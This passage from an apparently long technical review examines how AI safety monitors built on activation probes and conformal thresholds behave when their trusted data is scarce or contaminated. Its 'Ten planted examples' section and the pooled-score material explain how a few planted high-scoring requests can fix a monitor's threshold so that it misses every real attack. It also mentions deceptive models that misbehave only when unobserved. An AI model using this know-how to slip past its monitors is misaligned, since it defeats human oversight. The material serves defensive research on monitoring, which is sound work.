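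*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows the same asymmetry in conformal prediction more widely. Most conformal methods output a set of possible answers instead of an alarm. Their coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, and the share it misses corresponds to a monitor's false-alarm rate. Clarkson and colleagues prove that contamination changes the coverage of clean cases by at most ε times the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad examples, plus 1/(n + 1). For a 1% false-alarm budget and 5% contamination, this only places the false-alarm rate between zero and 6%, so much depends on whether bad examples score higher or lower than good ones. If they tend to score higher across the whole range, coverage stays at or above its target at any level of contamination, but there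 is no such guarantee if they score lower.

In one classification experiment, Clarkson and colleagues replaced a fifth of the true labels with random ones. Sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time contained it 95% to 99% of the time, but they were much larger than necessary. A corrected threshold brought coverage down to about 91.5%. The correction requires knowing the noise level, which they concede is not very realistic, although an upper limit on the noise may be enough. It also works only for wrong labels in classification, so it would not transfer directly to a monitor calibrated on harmless requests alone.

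Even errors that cancel out on average can make a method less effective. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) examines methods that pick promising candidates while limiting the share of wrong picks. Adding noise with an average of zero to 1,000 calibration outcomes reduced power, the ability to find good candidates, by more than 20%. Noise biased in one direction caused a severe loss of power, while noise biased in the other pushed the share of wrong picks well above its limit.

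### Ten planted examples

An attacker who can add to the calibration set needs very few examples to control the threshold. With 1,000 requests and a 1% budget, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who supplies the ten highest-scoring requests sets it. If all ten score higher than any real attack, the monitor will miss every real attack.

The number of planted requests needed to move the threshold grows only in proportion to the size of the set, so a set of 10,000 takes 100. Requiring more confidence in the false-alarm rate makes the threshold easier to move. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%, a company with 1,000 examples uses the fifth-highest score as its threshold, which five planted requests can set. A company with 299 examples uses the highest score, which a single planted request can set.

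If the company samples its 1,000 requests at random from a day's traffic, an attacker would have to send about 10,000 requests that day to expect ten in the sample. With a small source, such as conversations that users volunteer for review, the attacker would need far fewer. The planted requests could also be harmless. A question padded with long quotations from a toxicology textbook might score very high, yet a reviewer checking the set would correctly judge it harmless and leave it in.

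Similar attacks are possible when several organisations pool their calibration scores. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) covers dishonest participants who report the highest possible scores, scores near zero, or scores with added noise. For a monitor with a 1% false-alarm budget, the highest possible scores are far more dangerous than scores near zero. If a fifth of 1,000 pooled scores are false maximums, the monitor raises no alarms, whereas the same number of false zeros raises the false-alarm rate to at most 1.25%.

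### Twenty-two thresholds instead of one

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that tampering with up to a given number of examples cannot change a result. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) presents such a defence for image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. The method divides the calibration images into parts by a fixed rule based on, for example, the sum of each image's pixel values. It computes a threshold for each part, uses each threshold to form a set of labels for a new image, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

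Adding, deleting or relabelling one calibration image affects only one part. Changing the picture itself counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. If a label has more than r votes to spare, r such changes cannot remove it, and the same reasoning shows when an attacker cannot add a label. The certificate therefore applies to each individual answer, while the ordinary conformal guarantee holds on average over many answers.

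In their main test, Scholten and Günnemann divided 1,000 calibration images into 22 parts. They aimed for 90% coverage and measured 90.2%. With four tampered images, over 93% of the label sets provably could not lose a label. With 15 tampered images, over 87% provably could not gain one.

The voting rule explains the difference. By their formula, a label needs 18 of the 22 votes, so changing five votes can remove even a unanimous label, while adding a label that had no votes requires changing 18. In a monitor, adding the label "harmless" would suppress an alarm, so the rule gives stronger protection against missed detections.

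The method needs a larger calibration set because every part has to be big enough to calibrate on its own. With k equal parts, it needs at least k(1/α − 1) examples. For 22 parts, that is 198 examples at a 10% budget, 2,178 at 1% and 21,978 at 0.1%. Certifying against r tampered examples requires r more examples in every part, in case the attacker deletes some. The protection is also modest, since four images out of 1,000 are only 0.4% of the set.

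Tampering with the training data, which correspond to a monitor's reference set, is harder to defend against. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and let them vote on each label. With four tampered training images, the method could certify only about 34% of the label sets against losing a label, and the sets averaged 3.18 labels, compared with 0.94 in the calibration test.

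*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) presents a different certificate, which guarantees coverage in the worst case when an attacker alters the features or labels of calibration examples. As Scholten and Günnemann point out, this guarantee does not extend to adding or deleting examples, so it would not apply to the ten planted requests.

For pooled data, *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) summarises each contributor's scores, measures how far each summary is from its nearest neighbours, and drops the contributors whose summaries are farthest away. The procedure takes the number of honest contributors as an input and keeps that many. It might drop a group of toxicologists whose data is honest but unusual, and the threshold would then be too low for people like them.

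### Fifty labels

Accidental contamination is easier to deal with because nobody has designed the bad examples to get past a check. Bashari and colleagues compared four ways of handling it on nine public datasets. Three were tables of records, including credit-card transactions. In the other six, the normal cases were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the outliers came from other image collections, such as one of handwritten digits. The calibration sets had 2,500 records or 3,000 images, and the score's training data contained the same share of outliers.

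The simplest option is to leave the set alone. A second, Naive-Trim, deletes the highest-scoring examples without looking at them. In the experiments, it deleted exactly as many examples as there were outliers, a number a real company would have to guess. The other two options use 50 labels from a human reviewer. Label-Trim has the reviewer label the 50 highest-scoring examples and removes only the outliers among them. Small-Clean does the same for 50 random examples, but calibrates on the normal ones and discards the rest of the set.

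The table gives averages over the six image datasets at a 1% budget. The last row shows what a perfectly clean calibration set would achieve with the same score.

| Method | False alarms, 1% contamination | Detection, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Detection, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the set alone | 0.8% | 21% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7% | 34% | 3.6% | 50% |
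| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 25% | 0.8% | 22% |
| Small-Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfectly clean set | 1.0% | 25% | 0.9% | 24% |

At 5% contamination, leaving the calibration set uncleaned halves the detection rate. Naive-Trim's detection rate looks highest only because it exceeds the false-alarm budget. Some normal images score higher than some outliers, so Naive-Trim removes normal images too, which makes the threshold too low. A company willing to accept that many false alarms could choose a larger budget instead. With a perfectly clean set and a 3% budget, the same monitors caught about 46% of outliers.

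Label-Trim recovers most of the lost detection with 50 labels, even though a set of 3,000 images with 5% contamination contains 150 outliers. It removes the outliers that raise the threshold most and keeps the normal images with high scores. Bashari and colleagues prove that, if the remaining outliers still tend to score high, the false-alarm rate exceeds the budget by no more than 1/(n₀ + 1). The proof allows at most α(n + 1) labels, which is 30 for 3,000 images and a 1% budget. Using 50 labels exceeds that limit, but the false-alarm rate still stayed at about 1% or below.

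At a 1% budget, Small-Clean detects nothing because it has only 50 examples and needs at least 99. At a 2% budget the minimum is 49, so two outliers among the 50 are enough to stop it from detecting anything. The method becomes competitive only when the budget is looser and the contamination is heavy. With a 3% budget and 5% contamination, it caught 33% of outliers, about the same as the 32% from leaving the set alone, while Label-Trim caught 39%.

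Results were similar on the record datasets. On one of them, with a 2% budget and 3% contamination, 40 to 50 labels brought Label-Trim's detection rate almost to the rate achieved with a clean set.

These experiments assume that the reviewer's labels are correct. That is reasonable for telling a handwritten digit from a photograph, but reviewers may well disagree about whether a chemistry question is harmful. Label-Trim would also not remove the padded toxicology questions, because a reviewer would label them harmless.

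### When deleting suspicious examples helps

Deletion can work if it is based on something other than the monitor's own score. Wang (2026) analyses this case in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* A filtered set is a sample of whatever passes the filter, not of clean cases, so a threshold computed from it keeps its guarantee only for new cases that resemble the filtered set. How well the threshold works for clean cases in general depends on two properties of the filter.

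The filter has to remove bad examples much more often than good ones. If it keeps a share p_c of the clean examples and p_d of the bad ones, the contamination falls from ε to

ε p_d / ((1 − ε) p_c + ε p_d)

If 5% of the company's set is harmful, a filter that keeps 95% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones would reduce contamination to about 0.55%. If the filter kept 95% of both, contamination would stay at 5%, because deleting both at the same rate doesn't change their proportions.

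Among clean examples, the filter's decisions should also be unrelated to the monitor's score. Naive-Trim violates this as badly as possible because it filters on that score. If a company deleted the highest-scoring 5% of an already clean set and then calibrated for a 1% budget, the monitor would flag requests like the deleted ones plus 1% of the rest, a total of 5.95% of harmless traffic.

Wang tested the theory on a simulated prediction task with 320 calibration examples, 20% of them bad (ε), and a target error rate (α) of 10%. The bad examples had unusual inputs but small prediction errors, so they lowered the threshold. Without a filter, the error rate on clean cases was 12.9%, close to the 12.5% given by the formula α/(1 − ε). A filter that used only the inputs and discarded about 1% of clean examples removed nearly all the bad ones and reduced the rate to 10.5%, compared with 10.2% for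 a clean set. A stricter filter, which discarded about 5% of clean examples, reduced the rate only to 11.4%, because there were hardly any more bad examples to remove and losing more clean ones distorted the threshold.

When the inputs of good and bad examples overlapped, a filter that kept about 94% of each left the contamination at 20% and the error rate at 12.5%. Wang then used American census data to predict whether people had jobs, treating Californians as the clean population and residents of Texas, New York and Florida as the contamination. Three common anomaly filters could not separate the states, and none changed average coverage by more than 0.05 percentage points. Coverage was already close to 90% without a filter, so there was little to repair. Harmful requests often resemble harmless ones on the same subject, so a company should not expect a general-purpose anomaly filter to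 separate them either.

A company cannot determine the true false-alarm rate from a contaminated set unless it knows something about the contamination, so at some point it needs clean examples. Wang compared three uses for 32 to 512 clean examples on the census task, again with a 90% coverage target. When they were used as the calibration set, average coverage was between 89.7% and 91.7%. When they were used to choose a filter, the procedure always chose no filter. When they were used to audit a finished system whose average coverage was 89.94%, the audit certified 90% in only 2% to 10% of runs. An audit of this size can confirm a target only if the system exceeds it by a clear margin.

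Wang concludes that direct calibration is often the best use of clean examples when there are enough of them. Thirty-two are enough to set a threshold for a 10% error rate. A company that wants a 1% error rate but can label only 50 examples would do better to label the highest-scoring ones in a larger, imperfect set.

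## What theory says can be done with little or no trusted data

A company whose assistant receives a million requests a day has plenty of data, even if none of it is trusted. Whether these unlabelled requests can replace checked ones depends on what else the company knows about them.

### Two clusters of equal size

Suppose a day's requests, plotted by their activations, form two clusters of the same size and shape. The left cluster may be ordinary traffic and the right one an automated attack, or the reverse. The unlabelled data look the same in both cases, so an algorithm that has nothing else can't guarantee a better chance of being right than a coin toss. Collecting more unlabelled requests wouldn't help, because they would show the same two clusters in finer detail without showing which one is the attack.

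*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses this symmetry to explain why learning looks impossible once half of a dataset is fake. Outside information breaks the symmetry. If all harmless requests belong to one cluster, a single request verified as harmless identifies that cluster. If the clusters held 60% and 40% of the traffic, knowing that most requests are harmless would be enough to identify it.

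Knowing that most traffic is harmless does not show which small clusters are harmful, though. Suppose 90% of requests form one large cluster, biology students send another 5%, and attackers send the last 5%. The company may know that 95% of its traffic is harmless, but it can't tell which small cluster contains the attacks, because the unlabeled data would be the same if the two clusters' labels were swapped. This is the more realistic problem for a monitor, because many kinds of harmless request are as rare as attacks.

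Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to answer "cat". The hat works as a backdoor trigger, but a dataset could also contain many cats in hats by chance. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

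### A short list instead of one answer

Charikar and colleagues show that an algorithm can narrow down the possibilities for the mean of the good data's distribution even when most of the data are bad. The good points, which make up a share g of the data, must be independent draws from one distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. The other points can be anything, including points an attacker chose after seeing the good ones.

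Given at least d/g points, where d is the number of dimensions, their algorithm outputs a list of candidate means whose length is at most a constant times 1/g. With high probability, one candidate lies within a constant times σ√(log(2/g)/g) of the true mean. They call this list-decodable learning, a model that Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. If at least 51% of the data are good, the list needs only one entry.

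The list is short because each candidate needs its own group of nearby points, nearly as large as the good group. If 10% of the data are good and each group must be at least 90% of that size, at most 11 groups can fit. An attacker can build fake groups, but each one takes about as many points as the good group. Bad points close to the good ones are hard to remove, but they cannot move the estimate far.

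A small set of verified points from the good distribution can then be used to pick a candidate from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and say it needs on the order of log m verified points for m candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test for comparing two candidates. The test projects the verified points onto the line through both candidates and picks the one closer to the average of the projected points. The good candidate should win all its comparisons.

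Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the good points are normally distributed around their mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The list has ten candidates, all at least four units apart, and one is within one unit of the truth. With ten verified points, the good candidate has over a 99% chance of winning all nine comparisons. For a list of 1,000 candidates, 19 points are enough. Averaging verified points directly, without a list, would take about 4,096 of them to get within one unit.

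The difference arises because direct averaging must estimate 4,096 coordinates, while each comparison uses only the position along one line. The chance of losing a comparison also falls exponentially with the number of verified points, so a list 100 times as long needs only about twice as many points.

### The price of a more accurate list

The example assumed that the list already contained a candidate within one unit of the truth. Getting one that close can take a lot of verified data. Charikar and colleagues prove a lower bound for cases where the good data follows a normal distribution whose exact shape is unknown. With 4,096 dimensions and 10% good data, an error below about 0.3σ can require at least 1,200 verified points, however much untrusted data there is.

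Chen and colleagues avoid this dependence on dimension by assuming that the shape is known exactly, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For an error of at most r, they show that the list must have about

L = exp(c × log²(1/g) / r²)

candidates, where c is a constant, and that a list of this order is enough. The number of verified points is then of the order of log L / r², whatever the dimension. If all the constants were 1, reaching an error of 0.5 with 10% good data would take a list of 1.6 billion candidates but only about 85 verified points. However, the amount of untrusted data their algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so no company could run it at this setting. Their result shows that a small trusted set can be enough in principle, at a cost that would be practical only for much easier cases.

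These theorems are also not enough to build a working monitor, because they are about estimating the mean of the harmless data, and a monitor's threshold depends on the tail. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the company's estimate of their mean is off by one standard deviation, a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate will give 9.2% if the estimate is too low, or 0.04% if it is too high.

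These results also provide little information about linear probes. Charikar and colleagues' general bound covers logistic regression, a common way to train such a probe, but it allows excess error of up to a constant times 1/√g. A classifier that ignores its input has an error of only 0.69 on the same scale, so Charikar and colleagues call the bound "essentially vacuous". For some other linear problems, they show that a single verified point can be enough, because the untrusted data already rule out most of the possible answers.

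### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Anomaly detectors, by contrast, learn from trusted examples only. Researchers call the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when more normal examples are certain to bring a detector's error down to the lowest that its family of detectors can reach. The guarantee must cover every pair of normal and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, with a common rate of convergence.

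They first derive a necessary condition. Let π be the share of unfamiliar inputs in deployment, which the developer does not know. For every π,

lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on normal inputs + π × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

In other words, catching unfamiliar inputs as well as possible must not require extra errors on normal ones. This condition generally fails when the distributions of normal and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose students and attackers send the assistant the same question about a toxin, word for word. The monitor should let it through if most people who ask it are students and flag it if most are attackers. The trusted set of harmless requests is the same either way, so the monitor cannot learn from it which rule is better. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector can learn the task over all possible distributions.

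*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to AUROC, which does not depend on π, but the problem remains. If two possible attacks overlap different parts of the normal data, the best ranking for one may not be the best for the other, and we cannot tell from normal examples which attack will come.

Detection can be impossible to learn even without any overlap. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but that helps little in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^47 prompts of ten pieces, and in the worst case any prompt missing from the trusted set could be an attack.

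Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a simple example of the difficulty in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Each detector in their family treats one point between 0 and 1 as unfamiliar and all the others as normal. Supervised learning handles this family easily, but any finite set of normal examples leaves infinitely many places where the unfamiliar point could be. Flagging all of these places would flag nearly every normal input, and flagging none would miss the unfamiliar point. The example contradicts the 2022 paper's conjecture that, for families this simple, detection is learnable whenever some detector in the family is perfect.

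They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below π(1 − π) over all non-overlapping pairs. When one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, this bound is 0.0999%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of 0.1%.

### Conditions that make detection possible

Stronger assumptions give better results. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish cases where a fixed number of normal examples is enough for every distribution from cases where the number depends on the distribution, so nobody can state it in advance.

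| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable with a number that depends on the distribution? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between normal and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | If normal inputs fill a region of limited, known size |
| Normal or unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density, with known limits on how fast it changes | Yes | If normal inputs fill a region of limited, known size |
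| Normal inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| A convex region, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If the gap between normal and unfamiliar inputs is known, the detector can draw a ball of that radius around every trusted example and flag any input outside all the balls. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because none can lie inside a ball. Its false alarms come from normal regions that the trusted examples don't yet cover.

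Covering the normal inputs may take very many examples. If they fill a d-dimensional ball whose radius is ten times the gap, covering it takes at least 10^d balls with a radius equal to the gap, or ten billion in ten dimensions. Real activations probably occupy a much smaller part of their space, which would help explain why such detectors can work with modest trusted sets. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have favourable properties.

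Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when there is a clear gap between normal and unfamiliar inputs, for example when the unfamiliar images differ from the normal ones in both subject and style. They leave open when detection is possible for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble normal ones. Harmful requests are often in this second group, since an attacker can copy the wording of a harmless question. A monitor may still catch many other attacks, because the impossibility theorems concern guarantees over whole classes of distributions and do not determine any particular monitor's detection rate.

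### What each assumption costs if it is false

If a company assumes that most of its data is clean but attackers supply most of it, an algorithm that treats the largest cluster as normal will flag ordinary users and let attacks through. The company could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled data alone. Attackers are unlikely to supply most of the assistant's whole traffic, but they could more plausibly supply most of a small source, such as conversations that users volunteer.

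Defences can handle rare but harmless cases poorly even when most of the data is clean. Khaddaj and colleagues discuss backdoor defences that rely only on patterns with many training examples, so that a few tampered examples cannot change the result. They consider this unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful patterns appear in only a few examples. The toxicologists' questions to the assistant would be such a pattern.

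Assuming that clusters are separable is risky when attackers can adapt. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many backdoor defences look for tampered examples among the outliers in a model's activations, and that an attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in. A detector that relies on a gap has the same weakness. If the company overestimates the gap, attacks fall inside the balls and pass as normal. If it underestimates the gap, it needs many more trusted examples to avoid false alarms.

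Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. An attacker who weakens the trigger to escape detection also makes the backdoor less effective. But if some natural feature is stronger, their defence removes harmless examples and leaves the backdoor in place.

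A company can also reduce the trusted data it needs by assuming that only certain shifts will occur. Suppose it knows that students send 5% of harmless requests during term and none during the holidays, and it has prepared a threshold for each case. If it can recognise students' requests, it can choose between the thresholds by checking 59 random harmless requests, because during term there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from a student. Calibrating a new threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with the same confidence would take 299 harmless requests.

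*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves that a learner with examples of only one class, such as harmless requests, can learn to recognise the other class if it also has several unlabelled collections, at least one of which is close to the data it will be used on. This works without identifying the close collection, but it takes more examples as the number of collections grows.

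This approach fails if the real conditions are not on the list. If journalists arrive instead of students, the 59 requests contain no students, and the company selects the holiday threshold. A list of candidate means can fail in the same way, because comparing candidates in pairs shows only which one fits the verified points better, and both may fit poorly. To find out whether the chosen threshold suits the new traffic, the company would have to test it on more checked examples from that traffic.

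## Experiments on how many examples an activation probe needs

Experiments with activation probes are more encouraging than the impossibility theorems, at least about ranking cases by harmfulness. Some probes trained on fewer than 100 labelled examples separate harmful from harmless cases well, though others keep improving past 100,000.

### How a linear probe learns

To train a linear probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the language model and records the activations at one layer, which amount to several thousand numbers for each word piece. In the simplest version, the developer averages these numbers over the text to get a single list, x. The probe's score is

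s(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into an estimated probability that the text is harmful. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates match the labels as well as possible, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The language model itself stays fixed.

A probe with 4,000 weights can almost always fit 20 examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which would work badly on new texts. Developers therefore penalise large weights, which favours directions along which the two classes lie far apart. A handful of examples can be enough if harmfulness stands out in the activations, unless something irrelevant, such as topic or length, happens to separate those examples just as well.

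Harmful examples are usually scarcer than harmless ones. The invented assistant receives 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, and examples of the model itself misbehaving are even scarcer. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two possible reasons. Training may have made bad behaviour rare, or a deceptive model may misbehave only when it expects not to be caught. Models also rarely lie unprompted, so Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected examples of lying by having models play deception games, pressing them to lie, or having them continue transcripts in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably.

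Developers cannot curate examples of a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen, but attacks by users are easier to collect. Cybersecurity experts curated most of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues used to train their probes for Gemini, and the training set contained more attacks (1,969) than ordinary prompts (1,206).

### Three spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether plentiful harmless examples can make up for scarce harmful ones. They used probes on Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, to detect spam emails, and probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers. The dishonesty data came from a benchmark that uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else.

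They trained each probe in two ways. The balanced version received equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, such as three spam emails and three ordinary ones. The imbalanced version received the same three spam emails with 1,750 ordinary ones. In the other task, it received 340 honest answers. To stop the larger class from dominating, they weighted the errors of their linear probes so that both classes counted equally in total. With three spam emails, each one counted as much as about 583 ordinary ones.

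The table shows the imbalanced version's gain over the balanced one, averaged over the five best of 13 probe designs. The last two rows are for probes trained on emails and tested on spam detection in text messages.

| Test | Harmful training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
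| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A simple model explains much of this pattern. Consider a probe that points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and suppose both classes have the same variance, σ². With n₊ harmful and n₋ harmless examples, the error in that direction has variance

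σ² × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

Three examples of each class give a variance of 0.67σ². Three harmful and 1,750 harmless examples give 0.33σ², the same as six of each. In this model, adding unlimited harmless examples helps at most as much as doubling the number of examples in both classes, which matters a great deal with three harmful examples and very little with 100. Real probes can gain more, because harmless examples also show which directions vary for reasons unrelated to harm.

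The results on text messages are weaker, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call them inconclusive. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the additional ordinary emails made detection slightly worse. A likely reason is that a probe learns from 1,750 ordinary emails how emails vary, and text messages may vary differently.

### Synthetic spam

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam from one to ten real examples. For the five best probes, adding one synthetic email for each real one raised AUROC by 0.026 and detection at 1% false alarms by 10.4 points. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 designs, performance was best with two synthetic emails for each real one.

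Performance fell when synthetic emails expanded the harmful class to 10 or 20 times its original size, especially if the class had started with very few real emails. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of GPT-4o-mini instead of the features of spam. They read through synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to one another. Performance fell most for probes that compare a text with the average of each class, probably because repetitive emails skewed the harmful average.

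Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, and the researchers kept only emails that the model itself could classify correctly. Their probes therefore only had to detect a judgement the model could already make. A new form of misalignment may not be represented as clearly. As Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, if only the misaligned model can write further examples of its misbehaviour, its developers cannot easily check the quality or variety of those examples.

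### From 10 examples to 590

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes entirely on synthetic conversations and measured how AUROC rose with the number of conversations. The probes had to recognise three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test distributions, 14 in all. Each instruction-following distribution covers one kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

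Four language models wrote the conversations, half of them from each class. A general prompt contained only the definition of the concept and one example, and a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test. The table shows the AUROC of probes on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-27B trained on conversations from the detailed prompts, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The last column shows the AUROC of probes trained on real examples from the test distributions.

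| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Real examples from the test distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Instruction-following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Probes trained on 80 examples did almost as well as those trained on 590 for high stakes and harmful replies, but much worse for instruction-following. Probes trained on real data learned all three concepts equally well, so the gaps in the table come from the synthetic conversations. The description of the test also mattered, as instruction-following probes averaged only 0.71 with general prompts, even at 590 examples.

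To compare curves that start and finish at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L the value the curve starts from, U the value it approaches, and k its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement, because the denominator is 2 when n equals m. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high stakes and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

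A monitor usually needs more than half the gain. If k is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 200 examples for the first two concepts and 1,500 for instruction-following. A probe with a small half-gain size can still be poor, because its performance can rise quickly and then level off at a low value. The individual estimates are also rough, with the 95% interval for m spanning more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that rose at all.

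The concept and the test distribution together explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale). The choice of writer, probed model and prompt explained less than 10%. A company estimating how much data it needs should therefore first consider what it is monitoring.

### The coverage test

Instruction-following might need more data because each kind of failure is harder to learn, or because learning one kind does not help with the others. Checkervarty separated these explanations with a coverage test:

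1. Label every training example with its kind, meaning the test distribution it resembles.
2. Pick one kind as the target and make three training sets: examples of that kind only, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind.
3. Train probes on growing samples from each set, and measure their AUROC on the target's test distribution.
4. Divide the half-gain size of the whole mixture by that of the target's own kind. The ratio, R, is 1 if examples of any kind are equally useful. If only the target's own kind helps, R equals the number of kinds, because only that share of the mixture is useful.
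5. Compare the gain from the mixture without the target's kind with the gain from the whole mixture.

Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind and tested them directly on examples of the others. The medians below are for synthetic examples, and those in parentheses are for real examples.

| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, whole mixture | Gain kept without own kind | AUROC on other kinds |
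|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful reply | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Instruction-following | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 67% (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

This test included training sets as small as two examples, so its figures are not directly comparable with the medians of 22 and 164. A single kind of instruction failure was barely harder to learn than a single kind of high-stakes situation, and each needed only 7 to 11 synthetic examples of its own for half the gain. But a probe trained on high-stakes medical notes also recognises high-stakes conversations with a chatbot, whereas one trained to spot needless refusals learns little about contradicted documents. Checkervarty estimates that coverage accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size on synthetic data and 66% on real data.

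Instruction-following had six kinds and the other concepts had four, but this difference is too small to explain the gap in how many examples they needed. Even with no transfer between kinds, six kinds would need only 50% more examples than four, and the measured gap is much larger. The kinds within each concept also looked about equally different from one another in the activations.

Checkervarty turns the result into a rule for planning. If there are K kinds and probes trained on one kind reach an average AUROC of T on the others, then

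R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Suppose the company behind the assistant lists six kinds of harmful request and measures T at 0.7, which makes R about 4. If each kind needs 10 examples for half the gain, the whole mixture needs about 40, or about 360 for 90% of the gain if k is 1. The rule's estimate of R was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test distributions on real data, but for only 8 of 13 on synthetic data. The rule also doesn't account for kinds of attack that the company forgot to list.

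Although the training sets were small, Checkervarty decided when to stop training most probes by checking them against larger labelled sets of 290 to 1,908 real examples from the same sources as the tests. A company with only ten examples would have no such set, and might stop training too early or too late.

### Thirty-two examples from deployment

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the high-stakes task and the test data that Checkervarty reused. Its probes, trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples, reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and social media posts. Checkervarty's probes, on a different model, made nearly all their gains on four of those datasets within the first 170 examples, so most of the 8,000 may have been unnecessary for this concept.

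A little real data helped more. When McKenzie and colleagues took a trained probe and trained it further on 32 labelled examples from the dataset it would be used on, its AUROC improved markedly. The synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples, though it helped less as they added more real data. Synthetic examples seem to teach a probe the general concept, and a few real ones seem to adapt it to the data it will monitor.

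The test was easier than real traffic in one respect, because the researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of every example from 1 to 10 and discarded those rated 4 to 7. Even so, the best probe found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. They conclude that such a probe could flag cases for a closer look but could not be used alone where false alarms affect users directly.

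### Breadth that more examples cannot replace

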